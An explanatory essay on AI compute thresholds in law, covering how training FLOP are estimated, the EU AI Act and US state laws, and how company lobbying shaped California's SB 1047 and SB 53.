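# Lobbying to Change AI Compute Thresholds as an Alternative to Evading Them

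## What is a compute threshold, and what can a developer do about one?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation specified in an AI law. A developer that uses more than this amount to train a model takes on legal duties that mostly don't apply to developers that use less. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, counts three US states with such laws, California, New York and Illinois, all of which set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower one, at 10^25. A company that dislikes such a rule can obey it, press lawmakers to change it, or break it in secret. Which option looks best depends a good deal on how the rule is designed.

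### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. It measures the amount of work, not the speed. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP when running at full capacity for a week.

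For most language models nobody needs to count the steps one by one. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. That gives the rule of thumb:

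training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) offers developers this formula in its guidelines on the AI Act, for large models of the "dense" type, in which every parameter works on every token. Meta's largest Llama 3 model is one of these. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the sum is

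6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is also the figure Meta reports. A single A100 would need some 200,000 weeks for it. The total is nearly four times the European threshold and less than two fifths of the American one. Brussels therefore presumes that a model of this size poses systemic risk, while in Sacramento it does not even count as a frontier model.

The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, in which the developer multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre of which Heim is also an author, compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods and found an average difference of about 1.4 times. The Commission lets developers use any method whose result they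 judge accurate to within 30%. The choice of method can determine whether the law applies to a model close to the threshold, but it makes no difference for a model at four times the threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted to regulate the few models that might cause large-scale harm, and to identify them before release. Training compute suits that purpose because developers know it in advance. A large run can take tens of thousands of chips and millions of dollars, so companies plan it carefully. Compute also correlates with capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as its training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models that predict better tend to do better at practical tasks.

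Large training runs are also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25. They exclude staff costs and assume a chip price they acknowledge is optimistic. Academics and small start-ups rarely spend that much, so a high threshold exempts them without anyone having to define "small".

A panel of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked for advice in 2024 took the same view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warned against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as headcount, because these may miss key players. It said training compute might be the "most attractive option", as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). However,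 the claim that a threshold affects only a few firms is getting weaker. Grok 3 became the first model above 10^26 in February 2025, and Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

The main objection is that lawmakers care about risk, and compute is a poor measure of it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relation between the two is uncertain and changing fast, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. She points to small models that beat far bigger ones, such as the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which easily outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion. Her examples compare only parameters, but compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Meta trained its smaller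 Llama models for much longer than the standard recipe would advise, so the gap in compute is narrower than the gap in size. Still, 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens come to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far below either threshold, so the example supports her argument.

Some dangerous models are even smaller. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that generally favours thresholds, describes how researchers used a drug-discovery tool to search for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known biochemical agents.

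Heim and Koessler grant most of this. Compute loosely tracks prediction error, which loosely tracks capability, which loosely tracks risk, so compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. They reply that a threshold should serve only as a first filter. It would identify, with little effort, the models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models would then determine what precautions the developer must take. European law already sorts online platforms this way. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users have to assess the risks they pose, but the user count doesn't determine what else they must do.

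Using a threshold as a first filter seems a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, provided that the first duties are light and the developer has some way to be exempted. It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, since a regulator that relies on the filter never looks at them. The AI Act has a provision for each case. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer above the threshold may argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that matches them.

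Companies also argue against fixed thresholds. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a developer of language models, when she wrote her essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* suggests that policymakers consider thresholds that move and clearer rules for calculating FLOP. The company's involvement is no reason to discount the argument, but a sound criticism of a rule can read exactly like a company's request for a more lenient one.

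### What a developer can ask for

The most obvious thing to lobby over is the number itself. The AI Act has a second, lower threshold that helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. According to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's working paper for its 2025 consultation proposed setting this threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines set it at 10^23, ten times as high.

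The rules for counting compute attract less notice than the threshold itself and can matter as much. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates private synthetic data for training has to count the compute used to generate it, including any samples it discards. It may leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model, even when the new model learns by imitating that parent (distillation). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on bulk data, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1%. That share has been growing. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek put about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 into the later stages. Suppose a developer uses 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in all, a fifth of it after pre-training. The main run comes to 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so counting only that run would put the model below a law's 10^26 threshold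 without changing the threshold.

A legislature can also add a financial condition to a compute threshold. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing cost more than $100 million. The state's later law, SB 53, reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so a company with less revenue avoids those duties no matter how much compute it uses for training.

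The update clause specifies who may change the threshold, by what procedure and in which direction. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and note that the final draft of SB 1047 had no mechanism for it beyond an inflation adjustment. The clause determines whether lobbyists who want a different threshold have to persuade a legislature or an agency.

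A developer may also leave the threshold alone and negotiate over the duties it triggers, which can range from notifying a regulator to obtaining a permit. Weil and colleagues think that changing the threshold is often a poor way to spare a particular group. They prefer tools such as carve-outs for small businesses, lighter tiers of duties, or an exemption for a model that has been in use for months without adding to the risk in question.

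A government can remove the whole law that sets a threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere, at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office. Congress can also preempt state laws, meaning override them with a federal statute.

### The developer's options

A developer planning a training run that will cross a compute threshold can comply with the rules that then apply. In the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. From August 2026, the Commission can fine a developer that fails to do so up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

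A developer can lawfully stay below a compute threshold by using less compute to train its model. Heim and Koessler count this in favour of thresholds because, if training methods stay the same, a smaller run yields a weaker and so less risky model. But methods can change, and Maldonado lists several ways to reach high capability without a large training run, including distillation. Maldonado adds that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when answering questions rather than during training. A developer can therefore sometimes avoid the duties that come with crossing the threshold and keep most of the capability.

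A developer can lobby, which here means trying, openly or privately, to change the rule through lawmakers, regulators or elections. It can also withdraw openly, by leaving the jurisdiction, keeping a product out of it, or threatening to do either. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* raises the possibility that data centres will move to places with laxer rules. Such a move would do little to avoid the AI Act, because the Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever that company is based. A developer would have to give up its European customers to avoid the Act by withdrawing.

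The last option is covert evasion, in which a developer does what the rule covers and hides it from the regulator. It might understate the size of a run it has declared, leave a run undeclared, split the work into pieces that each look small, or outsource some of it. Covert evasion differs from training less because it involves concealment. A developer is not evading the rule if it picks the more favourable of two permitted methods and documents its choice, or if it misreads a vague statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that unclear definitions will lead some companies to do more than the law requires and others to break it by accident.

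The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of choices like these in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm's product gets worse or an organisation declines, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and readier to complain. Lobbying is a form of voice, and open withdrawal is a form of exit. Hirschman wrote that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave, so a company that threatens to pull a product from Europe is using the threat of exit to strengthen its voice. Easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman argued that Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks. Similarly, a developer that can train below the threshold with little loss has less reason to argue about where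 the threshold should be.

Covert evasion fits Hirschman's scheme much less well. Exit in his account is open and normally lawful, and it influences managers because they see sales fall. A company that secretly evades a rule looks to the regulator like one that is content with it, so undetected evasion puts no pressure on anyone to improve the rule. Customers who leave also give up most of their say in how the firm is run, whereas an evading company can keep lobbying against the rule until it is caught. Voice and hidden exit are therefore not strict alternatives. A company might evade a threshold while lobbying to change it, and stop once the threshold has moved.

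## How did lobbying change California's SB 1047 before the veto?

SB 1047 would have made California the first US state to attach safety duties to a compute threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amended versions between then and late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Companies and trade groups made many of their demands in letters during those months, so comparing the letters with the successive drafts shows which of those demands the legislature met.

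The bill's main duties applied to developers of a "covered model", so the definition of that term determined who had to comply. These developers had to write a safety and security protocol before training, build in a way to shut the model down, assess whether it could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and report safety incidents to the state.

### From similar performance to $100 million

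The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks. By 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as the bill was then called, had a more exact performance test. It covered a model if it was trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform at least as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

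Because the test was tied to 2024 performance, the threshold would fall over time. If better methods let a developer match a 10^26 model from 2024 with a fifth of the computation in 2027, the bill would cover the new model at 2 × 10^25. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) gave this as the purpose of the test in its analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explaining that more efficient training might soon make a fixed number insufficient. Wiener defended starting at 10^26 on the grounds that the largest existing models had used only about 10^25. Safety testers had found warning signs in those models but no hazardous capabilities, and he thought nobody could rule out such capabilities in the next generation.

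A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the whole definition. It wrote that nobody could tell what the thresholds meant in practice and that they would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that equating size with risk made the definition both too broad and too narrow, because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The committee rejected some of the coalition's other complaints but accepted part of its complaint about the definition. The committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted and recorded Wiener's promise to clarify the definition.

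He did so by dropping the performance test. In the version of 5 June, a covered model had to have used more than 10^26 operations, and that computation had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) reproduced this wording, with its own edits marked, in an analysis of 18 June, and kept both conditions. Since a model now had to meet both, the real threshold became whichever was larger:

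effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 FLOP and the FLOP that $100 million buys

At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and would buy 2.9 × 10^26 if the price halved. The threshold would previously have fallen as methods improved, but now it rose as computing got cheaper. The bill also raised the dollar amount with inflation from 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favoured the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the 10^26 requirement was effectively dead.

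Mowshowitz blamed industry lobbyists for the change. The Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, so Wiener hadn't needed the change to get it through that chamber. But Mowshowitz cited no letter in which a company asked for a cost test, and Wiener was already using the $100 million figure to defend the bill before the June amendment made it a legal condition. In April, answering the complaint that the bill would harm innovation, he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it applied only to models "today costing in excess of $100 million dollars". Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, used the same figure.

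The evidence that lobbying influenced the amendment is stronger for the removal of the performance test than for the $100 million floor. The coalition objected to the definition, the committee partly agreed, Wiener promised to clarify it, and two months later the amendment removed the test. The floor looks like Wiener's own response to the critics, though he would have had little reason to add it without their objections.

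### The line for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. The bill had to settle who was responsible if a company released a model and someone else fine-tuned it into a dangerous one. Early drafts treated every modified copy as a "derivative" of the original and left most of the responsibility with the original developer. The version of 5 June moved responsibility to the fine-tuner once the extra training exceeded 25% of the original compute. Mowshowitz, who disliked the cost test, welcomed this change and said it was close to one he had suggested.

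Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is 30% of the original compute, close to the earlier 25%. For a model trained with 10^27, it is only 3%, so a fine-tuner would take over responsibility much sooner than under the 25% rule. The committee was not confident in its number. It noted that, according to leaked specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI's guidance suggested that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, one part in 65 million, could begin to change a model's behaviour. Nobody yet knew how much fine-tuning it took to make a safe model unsafe, and the committee wanted a regulator to revise the threshold as evidence came in.

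A 19 July summary by the law firm Orrick (2024) shows that the fixed compute threshold for fine-tuned models had no cost test. Wiener had assured Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) correctly replied that the fine-tuning rule had no cost test.

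The firm's other arguments about the threshold were weaker. It called the $100 million floor largely meaningless because many AI start-ups had raised more than that, but the bill counted only the computing cost of training a particular model, and investors' money also pays for staff, failed experiments and later models. The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number would triple within a year. Those figures were for training from scratch, whereas the 3 × 10^25 line applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and no model had passed 10^26 operations by the summer of 2024. Finally, the firm warned that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would come under the law. The June text put the duties on a "developer", meaning someone who had trained a covered model or fine-tuned one past the line, so they did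 not apply to a start-up that adapted a model without passing that line.

Andreessen Horowitz's better argument was that a fixed compute threshold can become outdated. It cited the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers" using a performance limit that a modern smartphone would exceed. The bill's cost test partly addressed this problem, since it would have raised the effective threshold as computing got cheaper, but the firm did not acknowledge that.

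Anthropic (2024) proposed in a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that a fine-tuned model count as new once the fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the cost of the original, whichever was greater. The final text kept the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and added a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The June definition didn't include the $10 million figure, so this is the closest match between a company's letter and the bill's threshold language. The legislature left out the 10% alternative, which would have set the line at $50 million for a model that cost $500 million.

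The new condition would have exempted almost nobody at first. At the same prices, a fine-tuning run of 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $21 million, more than twice the $10 million floor, so the condition would have mattered only after prices had fallen by more than half. But it would have immediately given companies a dollar figure they could check without counting operations.

### Who could move the number

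Under the early drafts, only the legislature could have changed the compute figures. The Assembly committee's June amendments gave that power to the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that the bill would have created. From 2027 the Division was to update both compute figures by regulation every year, but it could not change the $100 million cost threshold. The committee thought the compute figures might need to move in either direction, because a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day prove dangerous, or models trained with 10^26 might look harmless beside others a thousand times larger.

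Andreessen Horowitz exaggerated when it complained that the process had no guardrails and might cover more start-ups every year. The Division had to follow technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, and to target the models that posed the greatest risk. But such criteria leave a regulator plenty of discretion, and a company may reasonably worry about who will be using it in five years.

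Anthropic wanted the Division abolished and its power to change the threshold given to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. Under this proposal, the agency could only raise the threshold, and only after inviting public comment. The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, gave the agency this power, as Anthropic had proposed, but let it raise or lower the compute thresholds. It also required a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve each change. The AI industry had one seat, as it had on the five-member board in the June draft.

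Anthropic lost the argument over which direction the agency could move the main threshold, but the bill's cost test had nearly the same effect as the limit it wanted. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25, a training run of that size would still have been exempt, because it cost only about $7 million and the bill covered only models above $100 million. Only the legislature could change the cost condition, as Inside Global Tech also noted. The agency could therefore raise the main threshold with real effect, but lowering it would have changed almost nothing. In June, the committee had written that legislators might have to act if a dangerous model ever became cheap enough to escape the bill.

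### Liability, enforcement and the new regulator

Most of what the companies wrote concerned the duties the bill imposed on developers. Only two of the fifteen changes in Anthropic's July letter affect which models the bill would cover. Anthropic accepted the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol looked like. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and applying it to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

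The company proposed deterrence instead. Developers would choose what went into their safety protocols. Unless a catastrophe was imminent, the state would check only that they published the protocols, followed them and described them truthfully. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. This approach would let companies learn from experience, but it relies on the threat of damages, and a company can't pay more than it owns. That is a serious gap for harms as large as those the bill covered, and it is the usual reason for enforcing safety rules before an accident.

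Andreessen Horowitz grouped its objections under seven headings, including the threshold, criminal penalties, civil liability, vagueness and the shutdown requirement. It was especially worried about a clause requiring a senior officer to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury. It also argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening commerce between states. Andreessen Horowitz mostly argued that the bill was a mistake, whereas Anthropic listed amendments that would win its support.

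The trade groups had started lobbying earlier. By June, the California Chamber of Commerce was telling the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill should regulate high-risk uses rather than the technology itself, and that it would make developers liable for failing to foresee what other people did with their models. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that the bill treated new models more harshly than models built on existing ones, which would entrench the largest companies. The list of registered opponents grew from nine organisations in the April analysis to nineteen in the June analysis, though no leading AI developer appeared on either list under its own name.

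Several companies wrote to Wiener directly. Google and Meta sent objections in June, and Meta's main concern was that liability would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter that month with more than a hundred young AI companies. They argued that people who misuse a tool should be responsible for the misuse. On 21 August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. He did not propose a different threshold.

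### Which requests succeeded

In mid-August, about three weeks after Anthropic's letter, the Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill with substantial amendments. The comparison below uses Anthropic's requests because they were the most specific.

| Subject | What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final text provided |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Let the Government Operations Agency raise it | The agency could raise or lower the compute figures, with the board's approval |
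| Threshold | Fine-tuning line at $10 million or 10% of the original cost | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| New regulator | Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No Division, but the board remained and the agency took over part of its work |
| Enforcement before harm | Only for missing or false protocols, or an imminent catastrophe | Main civil penalty only after harm or an imminent threat; injunctions available earlier |
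| Liability | Consider the protocol's quality when judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Criminal law | Remove references to perjury | An officer's signed statement, with no mention of perjury |
| Pricing | Drop the rule on uniform prices for models and computing | No such rule |
| Cloud providers | Drop the duty to identify large customers | Duty remained |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |

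Direct evidence, as well as timing, links the amendments to lobbying. When Wiener announced them, he said he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals, but not all. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between its own version and the original. It now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it was not certain.

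Others besides Anthropic asked for some of these changes, so the letters can't establish whose request led to them. Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the perjury clause, and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained of criminal liability as early as June. Not every amendment favoured developers. The June draft had required outside audits from 2028, but the final text required them from 2026.

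One of the California Chamber of Commerce's complaints backfired. Early drafts let a developer escape most of the duties by certifying that its model had no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber called this exemption a catch-22, because the developer had to make the judgement before training the model but couldn't test it until afterward. The Assembly committee quoted the complaint with approval and then removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to assess the risks. The Chamber had more success with the shutdown requirement. The committee quoted its objections and released developers from any duty to shut down copies that other people controlled.

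These changes did not win over the bill's firmest opponents. In a letter of 19 August to the speaker of the State Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the effort to improve the bill but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". According to Kris Yotam's wiki, the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9. Only one senator had voted against a stricter version in May.

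### Did the cost test already protect small firms?

By this stage, supporters thought the complaint about start-ups was false. According to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a question-and-answer page in favour of the bill, it applied only to models costing more than $100 million and would give the vast majority of AI start-ups little or nothing new to do. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that a company that spent less than $100 million on training, or less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model, could ignore the law unless it rented out a very large computing cluster. The only other exception he found was some whistleblower protections.

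Anthropic, which expected to be covered, agreed and told Newsom that the thresholds would largely exempt smaller players. The supporters were right about the direct burden, because a young company that spends over $100 million on computing for one model may have few employees but can afford to write a safety protocol.

The bill's indirect effect on start-ups is harder to dismiss. Many small firms build on open models that large companies pay to train. If Meta had stopped releasing its largest models because it feared liability for how others used them, start-ups that relied on those models would have been hurt even if the bill exempted them from every duty. No cost test for start-ups could fix that, because the liability fell on the company that trained the original model. The August amendments partly addressed the problem by requiring reasonable care and excluding harms to which the developer's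 own model had not materially contributed. It is unknown whether Meta would have found these changes sufficient.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom based his veto on the threshold rather than on liability, the new board or the risk to start-ups. In his veto message of 29 September, he wrote that the central question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill might give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could be equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.

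Both points resemble what the California Chamber of Commerce and its coalition had been writing since April, but Newsom may not have taken the argument from them. Hooker made much the same case that year, and it was familiar to everyone who followed the debate. Newsom also disagreed with industry about the state's role. OpenAI wanted the matter left to the federal government, but Newsom wrote that California had a role and that a state-only approach might well be justified if Congress failed to act.

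The governor's reasoning also fits poorly with what the companies wanted. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is to cover some small models, which would have brought in the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were trying to protect. The performance test that the trade coalition attacked in April would at least have covered models that reached the same capability with less compute. Wiener dropped that test and added a cost floor to reassure small firms. The governor then vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only expensive models.

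The companies' behaviour suggests that the dispute was mostly about the bill's duties, although the veto message makes it look like one about thresholds. The clearest case is Anthropic, which would not support the bill in July but cautiously favoured it by late August. In between, the rules on enforcement and liability changed a great deal, while the main threshold stayed the same. Opponents also continued to oppose the bill after they got the $100 million floor in June. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a successor that had lighter duties but kept the figure of 10^26.

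The threshold mattered most to advocates for start-ups, and even they were asking for certainty that the duties would never reach small companies. Large developers could not hope to avoid the duties, because any threshold low enough to be useful would cover their next models. A higher threshold could only have delayed the duties for them, so they had more to gain by arguing about what the duties required.

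## How were the thresholds in the later state laws settled?

California, New York and Illinois each passed a frontier AI law between June 2025 and May 2026, and all three laws now use the same two thresholds. They cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and they impose heavier duties on those that also earn more than $500 million a year. Few people fought over the compute threshold, which stayed at 10^26 throughout. Companies and legislators bargained instead over which developers would carry the heavier duties, how large the fines would be and who could change the definitions later.

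### California's two tiers

Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, first introduced SB 53 as a smaller bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added transparency duties for AI developers, drawing on the expert report Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The 8 July version's only test of coverage was whether a developer had trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what the developer earned or spent.

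That version also let the state's Attorney General redefine the covered developers by regulation from 2027. The new definition had to target well-resourced companies at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers turned out to be dangerous, the Attorney General could only send the legislature a proposal. Anthropic had sought a similar limit in 2024, when it asked that California's agency be able to raise SB 1047's threshold but not lower it.

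The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added the first size test at its hearing on 16 July. To be covered, a developer would now need annual revenue of $100 million as well as a model above the compute threshold. The committee said it wanted to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Anthropic had published a model framework for legislators that same month, which gave two examples of size tests: annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic meant its framework to inform the state debates. Its revenue figure is close to the committee's, but $100 million had been familiar in Sacramento since SB 1047, so the committee may not have needed the suggestion.

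The committee did not adopt Anthropic's alternative test based on spending, which left a gap in coverage. A new laboratory can raise several billion dollars and spend much of it on training before it has anything to sell. Such a company would easily exceed a spending threshold but might stay below a revenue threshold for years.

Amendments of 5 September raised the revenue figure to $500 million and split developers into two tiers. Every company that trains a model above 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". Before releasing the model, it must publish a short report with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework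 for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a big company can't avoid these extra duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

This revenue test applies to the company and leaves the compute threshold unchanged, whereas the $100 million cost test in SB 1047 applied to the model and so raised the effective threshold. SB 53 therefore covers some models that SB 1047 would have missed, although it requires much less of their developers.

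The September amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first fine could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost, or about $10 million for the cheapest covered model and more for any other. The new $1 million maximum equals 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, according to a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), so a smaller company above the compute threshold has duties but does not face this fine.

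Finally, the amendments removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. The Department of Technology must now recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the definitions. Its recommendations can address what models are able to do as well as compute and revenue. The committee expected that more efficient training might allow smaller runs to produce models with dangerous capabilities. The recommendations take effect only if legislators act on them, so a company that likes the present threshold has to keep the legislature from acting. Under the July version, it would have had to persuade the Attorney General every year.

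The evidence that lobbying caused these changes is unusually direct. The committee wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and its list of changes includes the higher revenue figure, the lower penalty, the loss of the Attorney General's power and the removal of independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

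### Who supported SB 53, and what did its critics want?

Anthropic endorsed the bill. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, it said it would have preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. It contrasted the bill's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and approved of the exemptions for smaller companies. It also wrote that it and other leading developers already did most of what the bill required, but worried that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back on safety work. A developer in that position has a commercial reason to want the rule, since it costs the developer little and stops rivals from doing less.

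The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter, these three groups asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a fine, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents, and clearer limits on a developer's responsibility for models that others had modified. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error. The final law kept the $1 million maximum and the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents.

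Their first objection was to the size test itself. SB 53, they wrote, "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited the warning from Newsom's expert panel that tests based on a company's properties can miss small developers of powerful models and catch big companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. SB 53 avoids the problem with big companies, because a company must first train a model above 10^26 operations. The problem with small developers remains, but the groups chose a poor example in DeepSeek. About 37 billion parameters of its V3 model work on each token, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

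6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is about a thirtieth of California's threshold. The law would have exempted V3 whatever DeepSeek earned. Covering it would have taken a much lower compute threshold, and the groups' letter did not ask for one. Large technology companies also had an obvious reason to dislike a rule that put the heavier duties on them and spared their smaller competitors.

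OpenAI took a different approach. On 11 August 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He did not mention SB 53 or any compute threshold. He asked California to treat a developer as complying with state law once it had signed a similar set of rules elsewhere, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements, and had also agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models. If California had accepted the proposal, OpenAI would have satisfied the state's requirements through commitments it had already made, and the threshold could have stayed at 10^26 with little effect on the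 company.

Lehane argued that federal agencies could run tests that a state can't, because some require access to sensitive information and national security expertise. He also warned that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese competitors, who were unlikely to obey them. In a post introducing the letter, OpenAI (2025) called the danger a "patchwork of state rules". The point about expertise is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the proposal, because a company can break a code it has signed or walk away from a voluntary testing agreement. California would have had no way of its own to check or enforce either commitment.

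The September text gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. It let the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules, if the federal standard was at least as strict. The July version had no such provision. European codes and voluntary agreements do not qualify, however, so the provision was of no immediate use to OpenAI. Lehane had also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from burdens that larger ones could bear, and the revenue threshold rose fivefold less than a month later. He had not proposed a figure, and others were making the same argument, so it is hard to know how much his letter contributed.

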